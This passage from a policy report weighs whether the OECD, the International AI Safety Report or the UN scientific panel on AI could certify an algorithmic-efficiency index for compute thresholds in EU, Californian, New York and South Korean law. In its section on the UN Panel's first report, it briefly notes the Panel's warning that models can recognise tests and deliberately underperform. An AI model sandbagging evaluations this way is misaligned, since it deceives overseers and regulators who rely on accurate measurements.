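The OECD is already admitting more countries to some of its work. Argentina, Brazil, Bulgaria, Croatia, Indonesia, Peru, Thailand and Romania are candidates for membership, according to Digital Watch's *OECD says governments need stronger delivery capacity for digital transformation*. Experts from Brazil and Saudi Arabia contributed to the OECD.AI Index. The OECD has also merged its members' work on AI with the Global Partnership on AI, a wider group of governments that includes India, according to the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page. Although China isn't a member, this partnership would be a sensible place to negotiate the method, since other countries outside the OECD could take part before the main choices were made.

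Since 1997 the OECD has let non-member countries join its chemicals system, and India, Brazil and South Africa have done so. A non-member that wanted to use the efficiency index could likewise accept the manual and let partners examine how it checks its developers.

China has cooperated with the OECD when it had a reason to. In 2019 it endorsed the G20's principles on AI, which drew on the OECD's recommendation, and some of its regions have taken part in PISA. It also belongs to the group of more than 140 countries and territories that negotiates international tax rules at the OECD, where non-members take part as equals. A similar group for the index would give China a say in the method and would be the most plausible way for the OECD to reach beyond its members. It would also make the negotiation harder, because American officials might object to letting China check its own developers, and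 Chinese officials would probably object to letting anyone else do it.

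## What the International AI Safety Report can and cannot certify

Unlike the OECD, the International AI Safety Report has an adviser nominated by China. Its past editions also include rates of algorithmic progress, which show roughly what a series of values from this body would have looked like. The writers can work quickly because they don't need governments to approve the text, but no government has promised to rely on anything they publish.

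### From the Bletchley summit to a yearly report

The International AI Safety Report traces its mandate to the leaders who met at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government commissioned it, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired every edition.

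The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out six months after the summit, with contributions from 75 experts. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), followed in January 2025. In October 2025 the team began to issue shorter Key Updates between editions. In the foreword to the first, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio (2025) explained that significant changes can happen within months and sometimes weeks. The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts. It runs to 220 pages, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

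The second edition of the International AI Safety Report narrowed its subject to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left out topics such as copyright and the environment. The writers consulted widely first, but they made the decision themselves, and they could drop a series of efficiency values in the same way.

The International AI Safety Report mostly summarises published research. For the 2026 edition, its writers also worked with the OECD on its scenarios and with the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, on predictions of AI capabilities. This is a useful precedent for asking an outside group to calculate an index.

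### Who decides what goes into the text

A team of more than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. The combined draft then went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers had full discretion over the content and took up comments where they thought it appropriate. The Chair had final responsibility for the content, and the Panel gave "technical feedback only", according to Bengio and colleagues.

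A government's nominee to the advisory panel can only send comments, which the writers may reject. Governments therefore could not have deleted figures from the Safety Report as they did from the IPCC's 2014 summary. The nominees do have some influence earlier, since the first group helped shape the interim report's scope.

This freedom also means that nominees can't commit their governments. In 2024 the American nominee worked at the Department of Commerce and the British one was the government's chief scientific adviser, but Japan's worked for Sony and Germany's for a research centre. Nobody would treat an outside scientist's comments on a draft as the government's acceptance of a number in it.

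According to a disclaimer in the 2026 edition, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any individual contributor or the governments that supported the work. Such a disclaimer is normal in a survey of research but would be out of place on a certificate. If a developer challenged an index value of 3, a regulator would want to name somebody who had formally vouched for it.

The IPCC also publishes reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. The Safety Report's account of its process includes no such step, so an outsider would struggle to learn whether a company had asked for a lower efficiency figure and how the writers replied.

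### What two editions reported about efficiency

The interim report's figures are out of date, but next to those of the latest edition they show how a series from this body might behave:

| | Interim report, May 2024 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency gain in the summary | 1.5 to 3 times a year | 2 to 6 times a year |
| Figure for language models | Compute needed halves about every 8 months (2.8 times a year) | About 3 times a year |
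| Study cited for language models | Ho and colleagues | Ho and colleagues |
| Total gain projected | 3 to 20 times by the end of 2026 | 10 to 100 times by 2030 |
| Growth in training compute | 4 times a year | 5 times a year |

The top of the summary range doubled between the two editions, although both rely on the same study of language models. This seems to be because the two ranges describe different things. The interim report's range is a spread between fields. Bengio wrote there that efficiency had risen tenfold every two to five years in fields such as image classification, game-playing and language, or 1.6 to 3.2 times a year. The compute needed for image classification, for example, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. The 2026 range is close to the confidence interval that Ho and colleagues calculated, so it expresses uncertainty about language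 models alone. A lawmaker reading the interim report could easily have thought the upper limit was three times a year, when the study behind it allowed for six.

Suppose a law had taken May 2024 as its base and used these ranges. By February 2026, 21 months later, the interim range would have given an index between 2.0 and 6.8, and the new range would have given 3.4 to 23. The lowest value to which the law could have adjusted a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have dropped from 1.5 × 10^24 to 4.3 × 10^23 on the day the new edition appeared, without any new measurement. The figures for language models would have given much steadier index values of 6.2 and 6.8, which differ by about 10%. A certified series could have been fairly stable if the writers had defined one quantity and kept using it.

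The 2026 edition also contains an arithmetic error that would matter a great deal in an index. Bengio and colleagues write that if progress continues at the upper end of current estimates, equivalent models could need 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. The upper end is a sixfold reduction each year, which over four years would be almost 1,300-fold. A reduction of 10 to 100 times corresponds to annual rates of 1.8 to 3.2, from just below the bottom of the report's range to just above its central estimate of 3. An index of 100 would lower a threshold of 10^25 to 10^23, while an index of 1,300 would lower it to less than 10^22.

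The same chapter has two projections for the growth of training compute by 2030, 125-fold in its opening summary and roughly 3,000-fold in the main text. Fivefold annual growth would produce the first in three years and the second in five, but the chapter doesn't reconcile them. One of its sources for the growth rate, an Epoch AI analysis, has "4-5x per Year" in its title. At fourfold annual growth, compute would increase about 1,000-fold in five years.

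None of this matters much in a survey whose main message is that progress is fast and uncertain. But readers of a certified table would take the numbers literally, so somebody would have to recalculate every value before publication. The custodian would also need a procedure like the IPCC's for handling errors found later. The Safety Report's description of its process covers only the review of drafts.

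The report's definition of efficiency would also need revision. Bengio and colleagues call a model more efficient than another if it reaches the same performance with less compute, either in training or in answering. If a new model matches an old one's performance but takes half as much compute to train and ten times as much to answer a question, it is both more and less efficient by this definition.

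The International AI Safety Report calls estimates of algorithmic efficiency "highly uncertain" because data are scarce on training methods, model designs and efficiency gains at inference. That warning comes near the end of the chapter, while the summary at the start presents the two-to-sixfold range as a projection. An IPCC-style confidence rating beside the range would have shown this uncertainty to readers who read only the summary.

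### One study and its authors

Everything the 2026 edition reports about the rate of efficiency gains is based on Ho and colleagues' curve fit. Each edition has had at least one of that study's authors among its writers. Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, was in the writing group for the interim report, and he and Anson Ho both coauthored the 2025 edition by Bengio and colleagues. Ho, affiliated with Epoch AI, was in the writing group for the 2026 edition, and the study's last author, Jaime Sevilla, was an informal reviewer.

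Epoch AI has influenced more than the report's treatment of efficiency. The 2026 edition gives growth rates for compute, data and better algorithms, the three inputs to AI progress. The compute rate comes from Epoch AI's own publications, and the data rate comes from a paper whose authors include Sevilla, Besiroglu and Ho.

This is not evidence of bias. Very few people have tried to measure algorithmic progress, and a writing group without any of them would probably make worse mistakes. Ho has also been one of the more open critics of his own result. His best guess in Epoch AI's overview is 10× per year, which is above the range that the Safety Report takes from his study.

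The assessment adds little independent checking, which limits its value as certification. A reader who sees the same rate from Epoch AI and from a panel of 100 international experts may count it as two pieces of evidence, when it is one. IPCC authors also assess their own papers, but they can usually compare them with many other groups' results. A certifier of efficiency values could at least bar researchers from choosing between their own estimates and competing ones, and ask someone outside Epoch AI to rerun the calculation from the original data.

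### Who takes part, and who runs it

The 2026 edition lists 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN as nominators to its advisory panel. The countries include China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Nigeria, but not the United States, which had a nominee in 2024. Neither the list nor the press release carried by PR Newswire gives a reason for the change.

The report still draws on plenty of American expertise. Its writers came from institutions including Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all supplied reviewers. But as at the IPCC, the American government has given no sign that it recognises the result. China's government, by contrast, has a nominee, and two Tsinghua University professors are senior advisers, but the industry reviewers include no large Chinese developer. The review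 therefore mostly lacks the people who know how Chinese companies save compute.

The secretariat is split between the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Mila, a research institute in Montreal. The 2026 edition lists nine staff at the Institute and five at Mila. The British government owns the copyright and licenses the text for reuse, and one of its departments receives enquiries.

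Bengio wrote in 2024 that the UK government had agreed to the scientists' "complete independence", and nothing in the published editions suggests that the government broke this promise. Relying on one government mainly puts the report's continuity at risk. The February 2026 press release describes the secretariat's role as operational support but gives no budget and no date for a third edition. If British ministers lost interest, the series would end unless another host took over.

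Mila's role also ties the secretariat to the Chair, Bengio, who is Mila's scientific adviser. Bengio has public views on policy as well. He argued to Transformer that an international agreement on AI was in countries' rational interest, making clear that he spoke as a researcher and not as Chair. A scientist of his standing could hardly avoid having opinions, but a government that disliked an index value would find it easier to attack one person with final responsibility than a board whose members disagreed about policy.

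Bengio also co-chairs the UN Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). His dual role should help the two bodies avoid duplicating each other's work, but it would be awkward if one certified an index and governments then asked the other for an independent review.

### How current its values could be

Speed is the best argument for having the International AI Safety Report's team certify measurements of AI progress. The 2026 report assessed research from before December 2025 and came out about two months later. Two rounds of IPCC review alone would take longer than that. A two-month delay leaves a threshold 20% too high with threefold annual growth and 35% too high with sixfold growth.

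A yearly edition is still too infrequent for an index that triples each year. The first Key Update appeared about nine months after the full edition, and by then the threshold would have been 2.3 times too high. Updates every three months would keep the error to about a third. That schedule looks achievable, because a short table of values would be far easier to produce than a new chapter on cyberattacks.

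However, writing the report quickly does not make its measurements more recent. Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023. Their rate would still be usable if progress had kept the same pace, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found an acceleration in 2024, which suggests that it did not. The 2026 edition could only report what others had published by its deadline. Bengio and colleagues describe reviews of AI capabilities, including their own, as "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field".

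The report's writers also depend on what developers disclose. They report that the public and policymakers know little about how companies build most of the leading models. According to a caption in the interim report, estimates of a model's training compute should be accurate to within a factor of two, or a factor of five for recent models whose developers don't publish it, such as GPT-4. If the model that marks the reference capability used a fifth of the estimated compute, the index is five times too high, an error equal to about a year and a half of progress at threefold per year. The Bletchley mandate gives the writers no right to demand the true figure from developers.

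### What would turn an assessment into a certificate

A government could already adopt a value from the Safety Report without the writers' permission. The EU, for example, could legally tie the threshold to the central estimate in the latest edition. But nobody has agreed what the central estimate measures, and the writers could change it or leave it out. The law would also need a fallback for a missing edition. Freezing the last value would let the threshold go out of date, and projecting it forward would mean relying on a rate that the writers had stopped checking. European legislators might also object to letting a project whose secretariat is partly inside the British government set the number.

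Governments could fix most of this at a future summit. They could ask for an annex with a fixed method and a quarterly schedule, pay a research group to take the measurements, and have the report's writers confirm that each value followed the method. Any government that wanted to use the index would declare in advance that it accepted values produced this way. This would provide the formal acceptance that is now missing, without line-by-line approval, and the United States could join later without renegotiating the method.

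Governments now tolerate the writers' freedom because the text has no legal consequences. If a value in the report decided which companies had to report to a regulator, governments would care much more about whom they nominated and what "technical feedback" allowed. Some would ask for a vote on the method, and probably on the Chair. The writers could lose the discretion that lets them work quickly, and the rest of the report might suffer along with the index. Transformer reports that Bengio did not expect the 2026 summit in India to produce treaties and thought informal coordination could still be useful. An informal process suits the report's present work much better than it would suit producing a number that triggers legal duties.

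For these reasons, the Safety Report would be better suited to reviewing an index than to maintaining one. Bengio and colleagues already recommend monitoring the rate of algorithmic innovation. Without a new mandate, they could publish a table in each Key Update that separates frontier from catch-up estimates and lists the data behind each estimate and how much confidence it deserves. If the OECD maintained the index, the same team could check whether the method still made sense, which would give the OECD the outside review it lacks. The OECD nominates only one of the Safety Report's many advisers, so the review would be independent enough to be credible.

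## What the UN scientific panel can and cannot certify

The UN Panel has a mandate that neither the OECD nor the Safety Report can match, because it comes from an assembly where every country has a vote. So far, governments have asked the Panel only for a yearly summary of research. The Panel's first report contains no estimate of algorithmic efficiency, and governments would have to give the Panel a new task before it could certify an index.

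### The mandate

In 2024 governments agreed to create a scientific panel on AI as part of the Global Digital Compact, a set of UN commitments on technology. Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires the Panel to publish assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The assessments should be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and they cannot cover military AI.

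Read strictly, those words rule out measuring algorithmic progress from scratch. It is less clear whether they rule out certification. If the OECD calculated an index value and published its data, the Panel could repeat the calculation and call this an analysis of existing research. But declaring that governments may rely on the value would go further than anything in the resolution. The ban on prescribing policy is a smaller obstacle, because a statement that efficiency has tripled leaves each government free to choose its own threshold.

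The resolution also provides for only one report a year, "including thematic briefs". In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) treats these briefs as separate publications that it can issue whenever a subject becomes urgent. Publishing index values every quarter would depend on that generous reading. A government that disliked a value could object that the Assembly had ordered a single annual report.

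The military exclusion mainly affects the choice of reference capability. The Panel leaves out chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military, but it discusses at length how AI models find flaws in software, which is also of military interest. A custodian could avoid most disputes over the exclusion by defining the reference capability with general tests instead of tests of cyberattack or weapons skills.

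### The members and their interests

The UN Secretary-General recommends the Panel's 40 members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are not eligible. More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated for the first Panel, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States, China and Germany each have two members.

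The terms of all 40 panel members end on 11 February 2029. The resolution does not stagger them, so the whole membership could change at once. That is tolerable for a series of surveys, but an index needs members, or at least permanent staff, who remember why the panel settled doubtful cases as it did.

Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution doesn't require anyone to publish these disclosures, and it sets no rule for when a member must sit out a decision. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the Panel has not resolved how it secures and demonstrates its independence. As UN experts on mission, the members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The promise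 has some value, but an outsider can't check whether they keep it. A developer just above a threshold would want to know whether anyone who voted on the index had worked for a competitor.

### The votes and the American objection

The General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The United States could have forced a vote. At the same meeting, it called for a vote on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

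By February 2026 the United States was objecting openly. When the General Assembly met to appoint the Panel's members, the American delegate asked for a recorded vote and called the Panel and its companion forum a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Republic reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. Ukraine supported the Panel but had serious reservations about the Russian nominee, who it said helped run a large state-owned bank.

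Maria Ressa, Bengio's co-chair on the Panel, told reporters in July that avoiding recommendations made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. That may be true of a survey, which an American official can use whatever their government thinks of its publisher, but it is much less true of a certificate, which works only if governments recognise the issuing body. The Panel's two American members can't provide that recognition because, like all members, they serve in a personal capacity.

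The governments that supported the Panel may not want it to spend time on an index either. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, stressed their inclusion in AI governance and the use of AI in health, education and public services. China's delegate asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. An indexed threshold would do little for countries without large developers. As the threshold fell, it could also bring their first sizeable models under foreign laws written with American companies in mind.

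### What the first report does with measurement

The Panel first met in March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July. Ressa said in the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report* that members wrote the text in about a month and a half and included figures up to May. That is fast enough for an index, but the gap between reports is too long, since the next is due in time for a meeting in May 2027. If the index tripled each year, a value published in July 2026 would be too low by a factor of 2.5 by then.

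The report's first main finding is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them. Several of the reasons directly affect an efficiency index, including contamination, which happens when a model memorises the answers to a test during training. Suppose a reference score once took 10^25 FLOP and a new model can reach it with 5 × 10^24 without contamination, so the index should be 2. Another model reaches the same score with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP because it memorised the answers. If the custodian counts that model, the index becomes 4, and the threshold falls to half its proper level.

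Deliberate underperformance would have the opposite effect. The Panel warns that models can sometimes recognise a test and may then underperform, whether or not somebody instructed them to. A developer with an unusually efficient small model could keep the model's score just below the reference level. The calculation would then exclude the model, and the threshold would stay too high.

The Panel also argues that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including its tools and users, not just the model. This is good advice for judging safety, but an efficiency index has to hold the tools constant, or at least report when they change. If someone gives an old model better software for searching and checking its work, the model's score can rise without any change in training compute, and the gain would be wrongly attributed to better training.

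### Two growth rates that cannot serve as an index

The Panel reprints two series from Epoch AI to show how fast capabilities are growing. The leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year afterwards. The other series comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It tracks the time horizon, which is the length of software task a model can finish on its own, measured by how long a human expert would need. The time horizon doubled every 6.6 months before October 2024 and has doubled every 4.6 months since.

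Neither figure is an efficiency estimate. METR's horizon counts hours of human work, not operations saved, although a doubling every 4.6 months is roughly sixfold growth a year, which happens to match one published rate of algorithmic progress. The Epoch series combines the effects of better methods and more compute, because each year's leading models also took more compute to train.

Separating the two effects requires knowing how many points extra compute would have added by itself. Call the gain from a tenfold increase in compute k, and suppose that the compute used for leading models grows fivefold a year, the rate in the latest Safety Report. The yearly efficiency gain g is then:

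g = 10^(15.3 / k) / 5

Raising k from 10 points to 15 lowers g from 6.8 to 2.1. The Panel's report doesn't give a value for k, so a government could get almost any of the usual estimates from the same graph.

The report's body contains no other estimate of algorithmic efficiency. The subject is also missing from the evidence gaps listed at the end, which include productivity, jobs, environmental impact and the effectiveness of governance instruments. The omission suggests that nobody had asked the Panel's members to think about thresholds. It doesn't prove that they think the question is settled or unimportant, because the Panel presents the listed gaps as examples.

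Epoch AI also supplied the data for the graphs of benchmark scores, investment and company revenue in the Panel's report, so that report, like the Safety Report, does not independently confirm Epoch AI's measurements.

The fast drafting also left small inconsistencies. The executive summary puts the share of 2018 jobs that were new since 1945 at over 60%, while the economics chapter gives roughly 60% for the United States since 1940. This hardly matters in an overview, but a certifier would have to catch a wrong base year because every value of an index depends on it.

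### Consensus without governments

Governments appointed the Panel's members but had no say in what they wrote, whereas at the IPCC governments approve the summary line by line. Bengio said at the launch that people who had seen the political wrangling over IPCC summaries had advised this arrangement. It protects the findings from the deletions described earlier, but it also means that no government has accepted any finding, even though 117 voted for the experts.

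The report represents a "broad consensus" among the 40 members, none of whom has to endorse every point. It doesn't represent the views of the United Nations. This arrangement is sensible for a long report on topics from farming to deepfakes, but a certificate issued on the same terms would not show whether a majority of the members, or any particular member, endorsed the certified value. The Panel would have to record a separate decision on each value.

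It would also need a different way of reaching agreement. Ressa said that 40 people from different backgrounds work towards a middle position, with the most contested claims needing the most evidence and negotiation, and that the result is the minimum everyone accepts. Erring on the low side may make a warning about danger more credible, but it would bias an index. If most members thought the value was 3 but a few would accept no more than 2, the agreed value would be 2, and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would become 5 × 10^24 instead of 3.3 × 10^24. Taking the median of the members' estimates would be better, and following a formula fixed in advance would be better still.

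When the Assembly appointed the members, the British delegate urged them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. They needed to do this because the resolution had not set the procedures. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text instead. The preliminary report's description of its process mentions a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings, but no rule for settling disagreements and no outside review of the draft. The Panel presents wider consultation with experts as a later step.

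### Staff, money and access to data

The secretariat's composition would also have to change. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments wanted this support role to draw on many UN agencies rather than the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies alone. That office coordinates the secretariat in practice, with rapporteurs from bodies such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union. The published staff list includes people for coordination, fundraising, communications, and editing and drafting, but nobody whose listed job is to collect or check data. The OECD would be far better prepared to calculate an index.

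Funding is also uncertain. The resolution limits secretariat support to the UN's existing resources and encourages voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund funded or otherwise supported the first report, and the secretariat acknowledges that the Panel couldn't have done its work without them. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres complained that UN members do not always pay their dues in full or on time. If an index went unpublished because a donor lost interest, every threshold that depended on it would be out of date.

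Even a well-funded Panel would have no right to see developers' records. According to its own report, government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. When asked what would help fill the gaps in the evidence, Ressa put independent access for measurement first, and suggested giving official statisticians and outside evaluators access that protects users' privacy. An efficiency index requires the same kind of access to data on training compute. The Panel's support might make it easier for national legislatures to require such access, though the Panel could not formally recommend it.

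### Designs that governments did not choose

The first draft of the resolution, in March 2025, had a committee of 20 experts to oversee the assessments and an advisory committee of 40, with members of both serving in a personal capacity. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, written for the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative, suggested turning the larger committee into a council of 40 governments. A group of 15 to 20 experts without current ties to government or industry would sit below the council, along with four working groups. The working group on capabilities and risks could also propose thresholds for evaluating both, which is closer to being responsible for an index than anything in the final resolution.

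Each working group would publish a report and an update six months later, and could publish more reports on urgent topics. To save time, it would release a preliminary draft once the group itself had approved it, and the final version after consulting the expert committee. With threefold annual growth, a threshold can become 73% too high in six months, which is still poor but far better than reaching three times the correct level in a year.

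Governments would have more influence than they do now but less than they have at the IPCC. Any council member could add a dissenting footnote to the annual report, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority. Suppose the experts proposed an index of 3 and one government wanted 2. That government would need 26 others to agree before the number changed. Otherwise, it could only record its objection in a footnote. This rule works well for a numerical index because people can still use the number when a footnote disputes it.

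The plan has a weakness at the final step, where the council would also have to approve the whole report. If the council could not reach consensus, approval would need a two-thirds vote, so 14 of the 40 governments could block the report. Morse and colleagues accept some political control because they expect governments to pay more attention to a report they have approved. For an index, it would be safer for the council to approve the method once and have no vote on later values, though governments could still attach footnotes.

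The council might also have made the American objection easier to handle. Morse and colleagues wanted it to include the leading AI countries by custom, since leaving them out would damage its credibility. A government that has a seat and can publish its dissent has some reason to stay. But the United States objected to the UN's role in AI itself, and a council with more power over the text might have provoked it further.

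In another submission, the AI Policy Lab (2025), the Swedish group to which Tucker and colleagues belong, proposed a scientific advisory board to oversee the Panel and review its work. The final resolution does not include this board. Without it, a Panel that both wrote the method for an index and certified the values would be reviewing its own work, a problem the OECD would also have.

In 2024, researchers from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Oxford suggested dividing the work between a UN assessment and a separate, independent one. The current arrangement is similar. The UN Panel covers AI's effects on societies everywhere, while the Safety Report concentrates on risks from the most advanced systems. In principle, each could check the other's work.

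### One scientist at the head of both

Bengio heads both bodies, which makes that check weaker than it looks, but a government worried about his influence has less reason to worry about the UN Panel. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, which sets out the Safety Report's procedures, gives him the final word on the content and on who joins the writing group. The UN Panel's members elected him as one of two co-chairs, and its text needs broad agreement among all 40 members.

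The larger concern is that the two bodies draw on the same evidence. The UN Panel cites the 2026 Safety Report for some of its central claims, including the "evidence dilemma", the problem that governments must act before the science is clear, and for the point that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. If the Safety Report reviewed an index and the UN Panel then certified the index based on that review, one assessment would count twice.

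One advantage is that Bengio knows both teams and could keep them from publishing conflicting definitions of efficiency, which would be worse for a regulator than having only one assessment. Most of that benefit would remain under a simple rule that Bengio steps aside at the UN, and a vice-chair takes over, whenever one body judges an index that the other has reviewed or maintained. The resolution allows up to three vice-chairs, and members with a background in measurement would be well suited to the job.

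### How the Panel could get the task

The Panel says at the end of its preliminary report that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". A request to certify an index would have to come from governments, because the Panel can't propose itself for the job. When a reporter asked why it had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release, both co-chairs replied that recommendations were not their role.

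The resolution that created the Panel also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and other groups, which is the natural place to discuss an index. The Panel supplies the science, and the Dialogue discusses what to do about it. Bengio defended this separation by arguing that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts. An index would fit this arrangement well because governments would choose the conventions that science can't settle, such as which capability to use as the reference and whose efficiency to follow, and the Panel would confirm that the method measured what they had chosen.

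The Dialogue is poorly suited to this, though. It lasts two days at most. The UN scheduled the first for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva, and more than 30 Panel members planned to attend. The resolution requires only one document from the meeting, a summary by the co-chairs, which may include an idea but cannot change the Panel's mandate.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, with the Panel's next annual report as its scientific basis. This time the co-chairs must also hold consultations among governments to reach "common understandings" on priorities. These will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. At that review, the Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference, and it could add an index to them.

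The Assembly could act sooner by passing a separate resolution, and the vote on appointments showed that it can act over American opposition. On the scheduled route, if the review gave the Panel the task at the end of 2027 and governments took a year to agree on a method, the first value would appear two and a half years after the preliminary report. The members would then have about six weeks left in their terms, and at threefold annual growth, efficiency would have risen about 16-fold since that report.

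For these reasons, the Panel would be most useful for endorsing the method, which governments would need only once every few years. The OECD or another technical body could then produce the values, so the Panel would not have to become a statistics office. The Panel's endorsement would give countries outside the OECD a reason to trust a method they had helped to choose, though it would not bring in the United States.

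The Panel already plans thematic briefs on subjects such as child safety and the environment, and it could write one on algorithmic progress without a new mandate. The brief could list the choices that an index would require governments to make. Delegates could then debate those choices in New York before any company knew what the index's first value would be.

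## How national indices would diverge, and what a shared one could prevent

Even if the UN Panel endorsed a method and the OECD published values, only the bodies with legal power over compute thresholds could change them. These are the European Commission in the EU, the national government in South Korea, and the state legislatures in California and New York. Any of them could adopt its own index, and two carefully built indices could easily grow at rates that differ by a factor of two.

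### Who may change the number

The EU's law comes closest to an indexing rule. Under Article 51(3), the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. It does this by delegated act, a rule it writes under powers given to it by the legislature. The European Parliament or the Council of member governments can block the act within three months, or six if either extends the period. A recital says the Commission's AI Office should consult scientists, industry, civil society and other experts (the AI Act Service Desk reproduces both provisions). An outside index could therefore serve as evidence, but the Commission would still have to decide on each new threshold.

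It is unclear whether the Commission would raise or lower the number. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that the aim is to keep singling out the most advanced models, which use more compute every year. The Commission may also add other thresholds, or designate individual models on other grounds, such as their number of users. The figure was still 10^25 in the text of 27 July 2026.

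The EU's threshold for systemic risk also has a practical floor of 10^23 FLOP, because the Commission's guidelines from July 2025 use training compute above that level as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all. The threshold would fall to that floor in 4.2 years if the index tripled each year, or in 2.6 years if it grew sixfold each year.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether the legislature should update the definition of a frontier model, according to AGORA's copy of the statute. The department must consider similar thresholds in international standards, and it must align with any federal definition as far as the law's purposes allow. An international index would have only a weak role in this review, because the department has to consider international thresholds but not adopt them, and an index is not itself a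 threshold. The statute also doesn't define an international standard, so it is unclear whether a series from the OECD would count.

An index makes it harder to meet two of the department's other criteria, that developers can tell before training whether the law will cover them and that outsiders can verify the answer. If the index triples each year, the threshold falls by 42% during a six-month training run. A developer could know its duties in advance only if the law used the index value from the day the run began.

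New York's RAISE Act originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that kept the 10^26 threshold and brought the law into line with California's. They dropped the cost test and replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with California's test of $500 million in yearly revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

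The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, an office in the Department of Financial Services will report every year from 2028 and recommend any updates, but it does not have to consider international thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the department's rulemaking power broad. But that power is for carrying out the law, and the figure of 10^26 is in the law itself, so the office probably cannot change it.

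South Korea's AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. BSA (2026), a lobby group for software companies, says the Act's safety duties apply only to systems that were trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, use the most advanced technology, and risk broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. The decree sets the compute threshold, and the government can amend it without a vote in the National Assembly, so an index could probably gain legal force faster in South Korea than in the other three places.

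South Korea might also drop its training-compute threshold before anyone indexes it. In March 2026 the science ministry launched a working group on reforming the Act. BSA, a lobby group that takes part, expects the working group to consider whether training compute is still a suitable criterion. That is only BSA's expectation, and in the same document it asks the ministry to postpone new safety rules until the review is over.

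| | Threshold (FLOP) | Who can change it | Evidence the law asks for | Room for an outside index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 10^25 | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Technological developments; views of experts | As evidence for each change |
| California | 10^26 | Legislature, with yearly advice | Scientific literature; federal and international thresholds | In the advice |
| New York | 10^26 | Legislature, with yearly advice from 2028 | None specified | The law is silent |
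| South Korea | 10^26 | Government, by amending the decree | No fixed test for the compute figure | If the government writes it into the decree |

### How the thresholds would drift apart

Three of the four thresholds are equal because governments copied each other. South Korea took American practice into account when it chose 10^26, and New York used California's definition. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* predicts that many other American states will adopt these laws wholesale.

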